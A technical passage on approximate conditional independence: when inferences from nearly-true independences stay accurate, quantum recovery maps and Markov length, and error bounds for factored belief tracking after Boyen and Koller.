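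Wentworth and Lorell later replaced the list with a single rule. If every distribution that exactly satisfies one diagram also exactly satisfies another, then the error of the second is at most that of the first. The faulty rule fails this test because the three copies satisfy the chain but not the reordered diagram. The proof uses a fact they call factorization transfer. If Q satisfies a diagram exactly and D(P‖Q) is at most ε, then P satisfies the diagram with an error of at most ε. For example, if a model that treats die rolls as independent is within 0.01 bits of the true distribution, the true rolls are independent to within 0.01 bits.

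A reviewer of the post asked whether such rules can be fully classified. For conditional independences in general, Studený proved that no finite set of rules can derive every valid implication, so a short, complete list of rules for diagrams seems unlikely. Researchers can still characterize restricted cases. For example, *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (2026) considers statements that several groups of variables are mutually independent given some others, and studies when one such statement exactly implies another.

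### An implication with no relaxation factor

Some implications that hold for exact independences do not follow from Shannon's inequalities, and these may have no relaxation factor. In Kenig and Suciu's four-variable example, the premises are that C and D are independent given A, C and D are independent given B, A and B are independent, and B and C are independent given D. If all four hold exactly, C and D are independent.

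The counterexample to an approximate version comes from Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*. It has four possible outcomes:

| A | B | C | D | Probability | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 − ε | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 − ε | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ε | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε | 0.01 |

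Three of the premises hold exactly. For each value of A, either C or D is fixed, so C and D are independent given A. The same is true for each value of B, so they are also independent given B. A and B are independent because B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever A is.

The remaining premise, that B and C are independent given D, is only approximately true. When D is 0, B = 1 and C = 1 each occur about 2 percent of the time but never together. If they were independent given D, they would occur together in about 0.02 percent of all cases. The conclusion fails by much more. C = 1 occurs in 1 percent of all cases and D = 1 in 49 percent, but they never occur together. If they were independent, they would occur together in about 0.49 percent of cases.

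For ε = 0.01, the conclusion's error is I(C;D) ≈ 0.0098 bits, about 34 times the premises' error of I(B;C|D) ≈ 0.00029 bits. The ratio rises to about 346 at ε = 0.001. It grows without bound as ε approaches zero, because the conclusion's error shrinks in proportion to ε and the premises' error in proportion to ε². This is an error blowup, even though both errors go to zero.

An inequality due to Matúš explains why the implication holds exactly but has no factor. For every positive whole number k,

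I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + (k+3)/2 · I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + (k−1)/2 · I(B;C|D) + (1/k) · I(B;D|C).

Every term on the right except the last is a multiple of a premise's error. If all the premises hold exactly, only (1/k) · I(B;D|C) remains, and since k can be as large as we like, I(C;D) must be zero. If the premises hold only approximately, a large k also magnifies their errors. At ε = 0.01, I(B;D|C) is about 0.92 bits, and the inequality bounds I(C;D) by 0.093 bits for k = 10, 0.023 for k = 80, and 0.145 for k = 1,000.

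If I(B;D|C) stays bounded, the best choice of k gives a bound roughly proportional to the square root of the premises' error. Reducing that error by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the bound by only a factor of about 10. This is much weaker than a bound that is a fixed multiple of that error, but it still guarantees that the conclusion's error is small if the premises are accurate enough.

Kenig and Suciu proved a general version of this result. For every η > 0, however small, there is a λ such that

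error of the conclusion ≤ λ · (sum of the errors of the premises) + η · H(all variables).

Making the extra term smaller usually requires a larger λ. They illustrate the trade-off with three numbers x, y and z, where x and z are not negative and y² ≤ xz. If x = 0, then y = 0. But no λ guarantees that y ≤ λx, because y can be 1 for any positive x if z = 1/x. With an extra term, y can be bounded by y ≤ x/η + (η/4)·z for every η > 0.

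The theorem covers only implications that also hold for limits of entropies, which are lists of entropy values that actual distributions can approach but perhaps never reach. Suciu (2024), in *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems*, explains that the theorem cannot extend to all implications, because some hold for every actual distribution but fail for some limits.

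Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities*, give a geometric example of this more serious failure. It concerns an earlier theorem of Zhang and Yeung. If A and B are independent, and also independent given C, then

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B).

In a plane whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a large prime q, let C be a random non-vertical line, let A and B be random points on it, and let D be a random parabola that meets the line at exactly those points. A random line and parabola meet about half the time, so knowing that these two meet gives about one bit of information, and I(C;D) = 1 − 1/q. Once either point is known, the line gives no further information about the parabola, so the right side of the inequality is zero.

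The points are exactly independent given the line. Without the line they are very slightly dependent, because they coincide with probability 1/q, and I(A;B) = (log₂ q)/q. For q = 10,007, the total error of the premises is 0.0013 bits, but the inequality fails by 0.9999 bits.

The entropy of the line and the points grows with q, but Kaced and Romashchenko showed with a second construction that the inequality can fail even when entropy is bounded. They fixed a large q and built a sequence of distributions in which the premises' errors go to zero while the inequality still fails by nearly a bit. This rules out even a square-root bound. They knew of no practical use of this inequality, so the example is more a reason for caution about unusual proof steps than evidence that ordinary arguments are fragile.

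### Near-copies and undirected graphs

The intersection axiom is used more often in statistics. By this axiom, if A is independent of B given C, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of the pair (B, C). It differs from contraction only in its first premise, which conditions on C. It also has no relaxation factor, because it can fail even when both premises hold exactly. For example, if A, B and C are identical copies of a fair bit, both premises hold because once B or C is known, the other gives no further information about A. The conclusion is false because either one determines A.

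Boege reviews conditions that exclude such cases. The best known requires every combination of values to have positive probability. A weaker condition involves only B and C. If we link each value of B to every value of C that can occur with it, and the links connect all the values into one network, then the intersection axiom holds for any A. When B and C are exact copies, the links form two separate pieces, one for 0 and one for 1. B and C each determine which piece we are in, so A can depend on the piece without violating either premise.

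These conditions save the exact rule but not an approximate one. Let A be a fair bit, let B be an exact copy, and let C be a copy that is flipped 1 percent of the time. All four combinations of B and C can occur, so Boege's condition holds. The errors are

I(A;C|B) = 0, I(A;B|C) ≈ 0.081 bits, I(A;B,C) = 1 bit.

The conclusion's error is one bit, more than twelve times the premises' total error. As the flip rate approaches zero, the premises' error does too, but the conclusion's error stays at one bit. The flips join the links between values of B and C into a single network, so B and C no longer share any fact that can be determined with certainty from either one alone, although they still agree almost all the time.

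In this example, some combinations of A and B never occur. Kenig (2023) proved in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* that the intersection axiom has no finite factor even when every combination has a positive probability. The proof centers on three bits that nearly always agree. We can get such bits by making A, B and C separate noisy copies of one hidden fair bit, each with a 1 percent flip rate. Each premise then has an error of about 0.041 bits, and the conclusion has an error of about 0.90 bits. At a flip rate of 0.1 percent, each premise's error falls to about 0.007 bits, while the conclusion's error rises to about 0.99 bits. The same happens with any redundant latent, since each observed part nearly determines it.

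If the number of values is fixed and every combination of values has at least some fixed minimum probability, then accurate enough premises guarantee an accurate conclusion. The accuracy needed depends on that minimum. In the three-bit example, the rarest combinations become less likely as the copies improve, so no single minimum applies to the whole family.

The intersection axiom matters most for undirected graphs, also called Markov networks, where two variables have no edge between them if they are independent given all the others. If every path from one group of variables to another passes through a set S, called a separator, people conclude that the groups are independent given S. Inferring these larger independences from missing edges requires the intersection axiom, so approximate tests for the edges guarantee nothing about them.

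Suppose an analyst leaves out every edge for which the conditional mutual information is below 0.05 bits. For the three noisy copies with a 1 percent flip rate, each pair has a conditional mutual information of 0.041 bits given the third, so the graph has no edges. The graph therefore implies that the three bits are independent, although they nearly always agree.

The separators themselves are safer premises. An analyst can test directly whether one large group is independent of another given everything else, instead of testing single pairs. If each premise mentions all n variables and the conclusion follows from the premises by the semigraphoid rules, a finite factor exists. For a conclusion about groups A and B, Kenig and Suciu first bounded this factor by the number of variables in A times the number in B, which is at most n²/4. They split the conclusion into statements about single pairs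 of variables and added up the errors. Kenig later reduced the factor to the size of the smaller group, which is at most n/2. For two groups of ten variables, this lowers the factor from 100 to 10. The same bound applies if none of the premises conditions on anything.

Kenig and Suciu also proved that the factor is 1 when the conclusion is that some variables determine others, as in the postcode example. They left open whether a factor of 1 is enough for every conclusion from premises that mention all the variables.

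## Rebuilding a system piece by piece from its neighbours

If A and C are nearly independent given B, someone who has lost C can draw a replacement from B alone, and the KL error of the result is exactly I(A;C|B). Repeating this step can rebuild a long sequence or a large physical system from small local pieces. The KL errors of the steps add for ordinary random variables, but the known general guarantees for quantum systems get worse much faster as the number of steps grows.

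### Resampling a long sequence

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be a sequence with true distribution P, such as the weather on n successive days. Keep X₁ and draw each later variable from its predecessor alone. The new sequence has the distribution

Q(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂|x₁) · P(x₃|x₂) · … · P(xₙ|xₙ₋₁).

The true distribution is a similar product, except that each factor depends on the whole past. The logarithm of P/Q is therefore a sum with one term per variable,

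log₂ [ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁) ],

and the average of each term under P is a conditional mutual information. So

D(P‖Q) = I(X₁;X₃|X₂) + I(X₁,X₂;X₄|X₃) + … + I(X₁,…,Xₙ₋₂;Xₙ|Xₙ₋₁).

By the previous section's rule for diagrams, the KL error of a chain splits into one term per variable. Every term is an average over the true distribution, even though the tenth draw starts from a value that is itself a replacement. Early mistakes therefore don't magnify later ones in this sum. Each neighbouring pair of variables also keeps exactly its true distribution, so the errors affect only longer-range patterns.

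If each of ten steps has an error of 0.01 bits, the total error is 0.1 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most 0.19.

The error at each step has to be measured against the whole past. The earlier bag holds coins with chances of heads of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. If we flip one of these coins many times and resample each flip from the one before, the error is 0.045 bits at the third flip and climbs towards 0.195 bits at later flips, because a long record almost identifies the coin and a single flip does not. Each resampled flip matches the one before it with probability 0.67, whichever coin produced the original sequence.

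The errors also add if we don't know the true conditional probabilities and use a model of them. Each step then has a second error term, the average KL divergence from P(xᵢ|xᵢ₋₁) to the model's prediction. If this term is 0.005 bits per step, the ten-step total rises from 0.1 to 0.15 bits.

### Quantum states

The state of a quantum system is a density operator, a matrix that gives the probability of every outcome of every measurement someone could make on the system. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which the probabilities lie on the diagonal and all other entries are zero. The entropy of a state ρ is H(ρ) = −tr(ρ log₂ ρ), the ordinary entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. For a system with parts A, B and C, the conditional mutual information is

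I(A;C|B) = [H(B,C) − H(B)] − [H(A,B,C) − H(A,B)],

which agrees with the earlier definition when the parts are ordinary variables.

Physicists mainly compare two states by their trace distance and fidelity. The trace distance Δ, the quantum version of total variation, is the largest difference between the states in the probability of any measurement outcome. The fidelity F is 1 for identical states and 0 for states that some measurement can tell apart with certainty. For ordinary probability distributions P and Q, it is the sum of √(P(x)·Q(x)) over all outcomes x. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time have a trace distance of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.995. In general, Δ² ≤ 1 − F², so a fidelity close to 1 implies a small trace distance.

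If B is an ordinary variable, we can examine A and C together at each value of B and then average the results. But a quantum B generally has no definite value before a measurement, and measuring it usually changes its state. P(c|b) also has no direct quantum equivalent, because we would have to divide the matrix for B and C by the matrix for B, and the result depends on the order of multiplication. Even proving that I(A;C|B) is never negative, which takes a few lines for ordinary variables, is difficult for quantum states.

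The definition of a quantum Markov chain therefore avoids conditioning. A, B and C form a quantum Markov chain if some physical operation on B alone can restore a lost C and leave the whole system in its original state. That operation is a recovery map. It has to use B itself, because no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and so it may leave B altered. Sutter credits Petz with proving that perfect recovery is possible exactly when I(A;C|B) = 0. Petz also found a map that achieves it:

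X ↦ ρ_BC^½ · (ρ_B^−½ · X · ρ_B^−½ ⊗ id_C) · ρ_BC^½.

Here X is the state of B, ρ_B and ρ_BC are the original states of B and of B with C, and ⊗ id_C extends the matrix to include C. For ordinary variables the matrices commute, and the Petz map multiplies by P(b,c)/P(b) = P(c|b), which is the resampling step from the previous subsection.

### What a small conditional mutual information guarantees

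Petz's theorem covers only the exact case. In *Quantum conditional mutual information and approximate Markov chains*, Fawzi and Renner extended it to states with a small error. They proved that for every state there is a recovery map whose output has a fidelity F with the original that satisfies

I(A;C|B) ≥ −2 log₂ F, or equivalently F ≥ 2^(−I(A;C|B)/2).

If I(A;C|B) is 0.01 bits, the fidelity is at least 0.9965. The theorem also implies Δ ≤ √(ln 2 · I(A;C|B)), so the probability of any measurement outcome on the whole system differs by at most 0.083 between the original and rebuilt states.

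Good recovery also implies a small I(A;C|B), but only if A is not too large. Fawzi and Renner bound it by 7 · log₂(dim A) · √Δ for Δ up to 1/11, where dim A is the dimension of A, or the number of values if A is an ordinary variable. Some dependence on size is unavoidable if the recovery map may alter B, because Sutter proves that I(A;C|B) can then exceed any fixed multiple of the recovery error, even for ordinary variables.

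For example, let A be a random key of 100 bits. In 99 percent of cases, drawer B holds a copy of the key and drawer C is empty. In the other 1 percent, C holds the copy and B is empty. When B is empty, C carries 100 bits of information about A, so I(A;C|B) is 1 bit. Suppose someone loses the contents of C. If they leave B alone and resample C, they have to put a random key in C whenever B is empty, and the KL error is 1 bit. If they also move the key from B to C in 1 percent of the cases in which B holds one, the KL error falls below 0.015 bits. The total variation is about 0.01 with either method, but KL divergence also depends on how little probability the rebuilt distribution gives to the true key. Any map that leaves B and its correlations with A unchanged has a KL error of at least I(A;C|B).

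### Recovery maps that ignore the far system

Fawzi and Renner proved that a good recovery map exists but did not construct it, and their map could depend on the state of all three parts. That dependence is a problem when we rebuild a system piece by piece, because A is everything built so far and grows at every step. If the right map for the hundredth piece depended on the other 99, we would need a description of the whole system to rebuild any part of it. Ordinary resampling doesn't have this problem, since P(c|b) depends only on the joint distribution of B and C.

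Sutter, Fawzi and Renner (2015), in *Universal recovery map for approximate Markov chains*, proved that quantum recovery doesn't need this information either. For each state of B and C, a single map meets the Fawzi–Renner bound whatever A is and however it is correlated with B and C. The map also turns the correct state of B into exactly the correct state of B and C. This is because the bound must hold even when A is independent of both, and I(A;C|B) is then zero, so recovery must be perfect.

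Sutter and colleagues also describe an application that depends on this property. Some quantum systems, said to have topological order, have several global states that look the same on every small region but that a measurement of the whole system could tell apart with certainty. Suppose two such states agree on A with B and on B with C. The same universal map would apply to both and start from the same input, so it would produce the same output, which can't be close to both states. Therefore at most one of them can have a small I(A;C|B). This argument links two separate definitions of topological order.

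Later work made the map explicit. Sutter gives it as an average of "rotated" Petz maps, one for each real number t:

X ↦ ρ_BC^((1+it)/2) · (ρ_B^(−(1+it)/2) · X · ρ_B^(−(1−it)/2) ⊗ id_C) · ρ_BC^((1−it)/2).

The average uses a probability density over t that does not depend on the state. At t = 0 the formula is Petz's original map. For ordinary variables the terms with t cancel, so every rotated map also reduces to resampling from P(c|b).

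The explicit map also has a sharper guarantee. Its output is within I(A;C|B) of the original in measured relative entropy, which is the largest KL divergence between the results of any one measurement on the two states. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the best measurement gives

Δ ≤ √(½ · ln 2 · I(A;C|B)) ≈ 0.59 · √I(A;C|B).

At 0.01 bits the bound is 0.059 instead of 0.083, the same as for one classical step.

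Sutter reports that the full quantum version of KL divergence, D(ρ‖σ) = tr ρ(log₂ ρ − log₂ σ), cannot replace the measured relative entropy. For some states, D exceeds I(A;C|B) even with the best possible recovery map. The classical proof that errors add uses a full KL divergence at each step, so it has no direct quantum equivalent.

### Repeated recovery

The general quantum argument adds distances instead. Suppose we have rebuilt the first k pieces of a system, and the result is at trace distance Δₖ from the true state of those pieces. We now apply a recovery map to the last piece to create the next one. There are two sources of error. First, the map starts from a slightly wrong state. No physical operation can increase the trace distance between two states, so this contributes at most Δₖ. Second, the map would be slightly wrong even if it started from the true state, which contributes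 at most 0.59 · √ε if the step's conditional mutual information is ε. By the triangle inequality,

Δₖ₊₁ ≤ Δₖ + 0.59 · √ε.

After n steps the bound is 0.59 · n · √ε. For a classical sequence it is 0.59 · √(nε), because the KL errors add up before the square root is taken.

| Number of steps, each with an error of 0.01 bits | Classical bound on total variation | Quantum bound on trace distance |
|---|---|---|
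| 1 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 5.9, so no guarantee |

With the original form of the Fawzi–Renner theorem, the ten-step quantum bound would be 0.83. The gap between the classical and quantum columns matters most when choosing how accurate each step should be. To keep the total below 0.1 over 100 steps, each step can have an error of up to 0.00029 bits under the classical bound, but only 0.0000029 bits under the quantum one. These are upper bounds, so real quantum errors may grow more slowly.

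### Small errors far from any exact chain

When I(A;C|B) is small, an ordinary distribution is always close to an exact Markov chain, but a quantum state may not be.

Sutter's example is a system of d particles with d levels each, in a state called a Slater determinant. No two particles are ever in the same level, and swapping any two reverses the sign of the state. Take d = 1,000. The mutual information between the first particle and all the others is at most 2 · log₂ d, or 19.9 bits. The chain rule splits it into 999 terms:

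I(S₁;S₂) + I(S₁;S₃|S₂) + I(S₁;S₄|S₂,S₃) + …

None of the terms is negative, so at least one is 0.020 bits or less. Let A be the first particle, C the new particle in that term, and B all the particles in between. A, B and C then form an approximate Markov chain. (For a particle in the middle of the list, a direct calculation gives about 0.006 bits.)

In any exact quantum Markov chain, A and C are not entangled, meaning that their joint state is a random mixture of states in which the two are independent. But any two particles of the Slater determinant are strongly entangled, and their joint state is at a trace distance of at least ½ from every such mixture. Ignoring B can't increase the distance, so the full state of A, B and C is also at least ½ away from every exact chain. This distance stays at least ½ as d grows, even though the error goes to zero.

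At 0.020 bits, the rotated Petz map still rebuilds C to within a trace distance of 0.083. Its output is not an exact Markov chain, which is possible only because the map slightly alters B. Sutter shows that a map that leaves B and its correlations with A unchanged always produces an exact chain. There may be no exact model nearby to use instead, so anyone who chains approximations for a quantum system has to track the recovery errors.

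### Reversing noise and preparing thermal states

Several theoretical proposals in physics chain many local recoveries. The quantum bound is often good enough for them, because the error at each step falls very quickly as the region the recovery map acts on grows. Sang and Hsieh (2024), in *Stability of mixed-state quantum phases via finite Markov length*, study noisy quantum systems on a grid. Let A be a small damaged region, B a buffer of width r around it, and C everything further out. In many states, I(A;C|B) shrinks roughly as e^(−r/ξ), where ξ is called the Markov length.

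A recovery map on A and B can then reverse noise that struck A, with an error of at most 0.59 · √I(A;C|B). To reverse noise across the whole grid, Sang and Hsieh divide its action into many small local operations. They arrange these in layers so that operations in the same layer are at least 2r apart. For each operation they compute a recovery map from the local state just before that operation, and they apply the maps in reverse order. The total error is at most the sum of the errors of the separate recoveries. For a grid of width L, a time step δt and a target error ε, a sufficient buffer width is

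r ≥ ξ · log(poly(L)/(ε · δt)),

where poly(L) is some fixed power of L.

Suppose that I(A;C|B) is exactly e^(−r/ξ) bits. To keep the total error at 0.01, a million recoveries then need a buffer about 36 Markov lengths wide, and a billion need one about 50 wide. For a fixed buffer, the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the width needed to keep it at 0.01 grows only with the logarithm of that number. *Stability of mixed-state phases under weak decoherence* (2025) gives the same logarithmic scaling.

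Sang and Hsieh tested the idea numerically on the toric code, a grid of qubits (two-level quantum systems) that protects information by spreading it over the whole grid. They applied noise that flips the phase of each qubit with probability p. At p = 0.05 and p = 0.15, I(A;C|B) fell exponentially with the buffer width r. Near p = 0.11, where the noise becomes too strong for error correction, it fell more slowly, at about r^−1.1.

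Local recovery can also prepare a thermal state, the state of a system in equilibrium at a fixed temperature. *Polylog-depth Quantum Thermal Simulation via Local Recovery Channels* (Hakoshima, Iwaki and Yoshioka, 2026) shows how to build such a state one site at a time. Each Petz map acts only on finished sites within distance R of the new one, and is computed from a patch that extends a further distance ℓ rather than from the whole system. These two restrictions cause errors that shrink exponentially with R and ℓ, apart from a polynomial factor, and the total error for N sites is at most N times the error at one site. Choosing R and ℓ proportional to log(N/ε) is therefore enough for a total error of ε. The proof requires a high temperature and assumes that distant parts of the system have little effect on each local description.

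Earlier results needed fewer rounds of recovery. *Quantum Approximate Markov Chains are Thermal* (2016) showed that two layers of operations, each acting on about log² n qubits, can prepare the thermal state of a chain of n qubits. *Finite correlation length implies efficient preparation of quantum thermal states* (2016) proved a similar result for grids, assuming that correlations and conditional mutual information both decay uniformly with distance.

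### When the Markov length becomes infinite

Sang and Hsieh's argument requires the Markov length to stay finite while the noise acts. They expected it to stay finite under a small perturbation, but stated this as an assumption, without proof. Two papers from October 2026 show that this assumption can fail. Negari, Zou and Hsieh (2026), in *Instability of Markov chains under infinitesimal coherent dissipation*, start from a chain of sites with no correlations and apply local noise for an arbitrarily short time. I(A;C|B) then falls only as b^−4, where b is the buffer width, so no finite Markov length describes it. Newsom and Levin (2026), in *An Instability of the Quantum Markov Length*, found the same decay after two layers of arbitrarily weak operations on neighbouring sites.

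Both examples rely on a pattern whose sign alternates from site to site. The noise acts on the sum of two neighbouring sites, so it doesn't affect this pattern, which stays exactly empty. Similar patterns stay nearly empty. Entropy contains the function x · log x, whose slope becomes infinite at x = 0, so the nearly empty patterns leave small long-range terms in I(A;C|B).

Newsom and Levin show that the effect disappears and exponential decay returns if the noise weights the two neighbours unequally, or if the chain starts at any temperature above zero. The effect is still an obstacle to a general theorem, because it shows that weak local noise doesn't always preserve a finite Markov length.

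Recovery can still work when decay is slow, but it needs a wider buffer. Negari and colleagues consider a system of length L in which I(A;C|B) falls as b^−α, where b is the buffer width. Each recovery then has an error proportional to b^(−α/2). With about L recoveries and a buffer of width L^β, the total error is proportional to L^(1−αβ/2). If α is greater than 2, the total error can go to zero as L grows even with a buffer much narrower than the system. For α = 4, a buffer of width L^0.75 gives a total error proportional to L^−0.5. The square root and the sum over steps affect the required buffer width much more here than under exponential decay, where they change it only by a modest factor.

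### Classical counterparts

For ordinary variables, resampling from the true conditional probabilities avoids most of these difficulties. The KL errors add, the resampling rule needs only local information, and an exact chain is always nearby. This advantage depends on knowing each step's KL error under the true distribution. If we know only that each step is within 0.059 in total variation, we have to add the distances, which gives a ten-step bound of 0.59, as in the quantum case.

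Classical thermal states are even easier to rebuild. Hakoshima and colleagues note that if the interactions have a finite range, a buffer wider than that range makes A and C exactly independent given the buffer, at every temperature above zero. Someone who loses a region can therefore redraw it from the surrounding sites with no error.

This exactness disappears if something keeps the system slightly out of equilibrium. Chen and Grover (2026), in *Markov length can diverge in systems whose universal physics is spatially Markovian*, study classical systems at a critical point, where correlations already extend over long distances. They add a weak force that breaks detailed balance, the equilibrium condition that every change happens as often as its reverse. I(A;C|B), which was zero for wide buffers before the force was added, then typically decays as a power of the buffer width. In an exactly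 solvable model, it decays as the inverse sixth power. I(A;C|B) still goes to zero if every region grows in proportion while the spacing between sites stays fixed, so a coarse description of the system can have almost no error even though the site-by-site description has an infinite Markov length.

Chen and Grover argue that a similar force can have this effect even on a system that starts with only short-range correlations, if its dynamics conserve some quantity, because large-scale fluctuations then fade slowly. These results describe the state a system eventually settles into. Newsom and Levin instead consider a few rounds of weak local noise in a classical system whose parts start out independent. They leave open whether I(A;C|B) must then fall exponentially.

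## Tracking a changing system with a simplified belief

In the previous section, the errors of repeated approximations added up even in the best case, so a long enough chain would exceed any limit on the total error. When an observer tracks a noisy system over time, the total error can stay bounded however many approximations the observer makes, because randomness in the system gradually erases the effect of past mistakes.

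### A belief that treats the parts as independent

Suppose an observer has noisy sensor readings from a motorway and wants to know what each car is doing. The observer's belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the whole system, given all readings so far. An exact belief over 30 yes-or-no variables needs about a billion probabilities, though 30 would be enough if the variables were independent. But even when each car interacts with only a few others, the effects spread, and soon every car is correlated with every other.

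Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, proposed discarding these correlations after every step. The observer divides the variables into clusters, such as one cluster per car, and stores a separate distribution for each. Every time step then has three stages:

1. **Predict.** Multiply the cluster distributions to get a belief about the whole system, and apply the transition model, which gives the probability of each next state from each current state.
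2. **Observe.** Multiply the probability of each state by the probability of the new reading in that state, and rescale so that the total is 1.
3. **Simplify.** Compute the new distribution of each cluster and store only those.

The stored belief has a smaller KL divergence from the belief before simplification than any other belief in which the clusters are independent. A standard algorithm for Bayesian networks can compute the cluster distributions without listing every state of the system.

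### Why the errors level off

The argument depends on how much the random dynamics blur the difference between two starting states. Write T(j|i) for the probability of moving from state i to state j. Boyen and Koller define the minimal mixing rate as

γ = min over all pairs i, k of Σⱼ min( T(j|i), T(j|k) ).

The quantity γ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states. It is 1 if the next state does not depend on the current one, and 0 if some pair of states has no possible next state in common. For example, if a machine switches between working and faulty with probability 0.05 per step, the next-state probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 from one state and 0.05 and 0.95 from the other. The smaller probability for each next state is 0.05, so γ = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

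Let P be the exact belief and Q the observer's belief, and let P′ and Q′ be the same beliefs after the prediction stage. Boyen and Koller proved that

D(P′‖Q′) ≤ (1 − γ) · D(P‖Q).

The proof splits the random move into two parts. First, the system enters a reset state with probability γ and otherwise stays where it is. Then it moves to its next state. Because the next-state distributions always overlap by at least γ, we can choose the two parts so that a system in the reset state moves the same way under both beliefs. After the first part, the reset state has probability γ under both P and Q, so it adds nothing to the divergence. The other states contribute exactly (1 − γ) · D(P‖Q). The second part cannot increase this divergence, because applying the same random process to two distributions never increases their KL divergence.

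Each simplification adds a new error of at most ε. Since KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, ε is not simply the divergence between the beliefs before and after simplifying. It is the most that one simplification can add to the divergence from the exact belief to the observer's. If Eₜ is the error after t steps, then

Eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − γ) · Eₜ + ε.

An observer who starts with the exact belief therefore has an error of at most

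ε + (1 − γ)ε + … + (1 − γ)ᵗ⁻¹ε = ε · [1 − (1 − γ)ᵗ] / γ ≤ ε/γ.

For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 bits, the error never exceeds 0.1 bits:

| Steps | Bound for γ = 0.1 | Bound if errors only add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 10 | 0.065 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 50 | 0.099 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.100 bits | 10 bits |

The contribution of any single mistake halves in about seven steps.

### How observations enter

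A new reading can increase the error. Suppose the probability that the machine is faulty is 0.1 under the exact belief and 0.01 under the observer's, a divergence of 0.21 bits. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is working. If the alarm sounds, the two probabilities rise to 0.5 and 0.08, and the divergence rises to 0.86 bits. If it doesn't, the divergence falls to 0.026 bits. The alarm sounds 18 percent of the time, so the average divergence after a reading is 0.175 bits, slightly less than before.

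The average divergence after a reading is never higher than the divergence before it. Both beliefs use the same probabilities for readings given states, so the divergence over states and readings together equals the divergence over states alone. The chain rule splits this total into the divergence between the two beliefs' predictions of the reading and the average divergence after the reading. Neither part is negative, so the second cannot exceed the total. Boyen and Koller chose KL divergence partly for this property. With Euclidean distance, every possible reading increases the error in some cases.

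The bound of ε/γ therefore applies to the error averaged over sequences of readings, each weighted by how often the system produces it. In the example, the average error is at most 0.1 bits, so the chance that the error exceeds 1 bit at any given time is at most 10 percent. An unlikely run of readings can make the belief very inaccurate, but the expected error then shrinks again at the same rate. The argument also assumes that the observer's transition model is correct.

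### When γ is too small

This protection weakens as the dynamics become more predictable. If the machine switches state with probability 0.0005 instead of 0.05, γ falls to 0.001 and the bound rises to 10 bits. If the system is deterministic and at least two states have different successors, γ is zero, and the theorem guarantees only that errors grow by at most ε per step.

A quantity that never changes has the same effect. Suppose the system includes a coin of unknown bias. Two states that differ in the bias can never lead to the same next state, so γ is zero for the system as a whole, however noisy everything else is. Readings may eventually correct a mistake about the bias, but the theorem shows only that they do no harm on average.

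Large systems can have a tiny γ even if every part is noisy. Boyen and Koller consider N bits that flip independently with probability δ per step. Each bit alone has a mixing rate of 2δ, but the mixing rate of the whole system is at most (4δ)^(N/2). For 20 bits with δ = 0.05, this is about 0.0000001, and the bound for ε = 0.01 becomes roughly 100,000 bits. The worst case is a pair of opposite states, such as all zeros and all ones. For both to lead to the same next state, each bit has to flip from one of the two.

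Boyen and Koller avoid this problem by using the fact that the observer's belief treats the clusters as independent. The exact belief need not do so. If the clusters really do evolve independently, the whole system's error shrinks at least as fast as the slowest cluster's mixing rate implies. If they interact, the guaranteed rate is

γ* = (γ/r)^q,

where γ is the smallest mixing rate of any cluster, r is the largest number of clusters that one cluster depends on, and q is the largest number that one cluster influences. Both counts include the cluster itself. The exponent q appears because the dynamics must erase a cluster's old value separately in every cluster it influences.

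The rate γ* does not depend on the total number of clusters, but it falls quickly as the clusters interact more. With γ = 0.1 and r = q = 2, γ* is 0.0025, and the bound for ε = 0.01 is 4 bits. If one cluster influences three clusters instead of two, the bound rises to 80 bits.

### The original experiments

Boyen and Koller tested the method on two existing models, one of freeway traffic and one of a water purification plant. They simulated readings from each model and compared the simplified belief with the exact one at every step. They reported the errors in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

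The traffic model's belief covers ten variables, which form two weakly interacting groups of five. With one cluster per group, a step took 0.11 seconds instead of 1.72. In a typical run, the error averaged 0.0007, with occasional spikes of up to 0.065, and did not appear to grow. For the water plant, three clusters made each step 31 times faster. Over 3,000 steps, the error averaged 0.006 and stayed below 0.06, apart from one spike to 0.14.

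They also compared three ways of dividing the traffic variables, averaging the error over eight runs:

| Cluster sizes | Guaranteed rate γ* | Average error | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 | 15 |
| 3, 2, 4, 1 (splits both groups of five) | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 | 20 |
| 3, 3, 4 (ignores the model's structure) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 | 20 |

The experiments support the claim that errors level off, but the theorem does not explain why they are so small. For the first division, ε/γ* is 25 million times the error of one simplification. The theory was more useful for ranking the divisions. The third has the lowest γ* and did worst. The second has about the same γ* as the first, but it cuts through strongly interacting groups, so each simplification discards more. (The second and third divisions also break one of the theorem's conditions, because some of their clusters influence each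 other within a single time step.)

Readings reduced the error more than the theorem guarantees. Without them, the error settled at a constant level, whereas with them it fluctuated more but was typically much lower on average.

### How much each simplification discards

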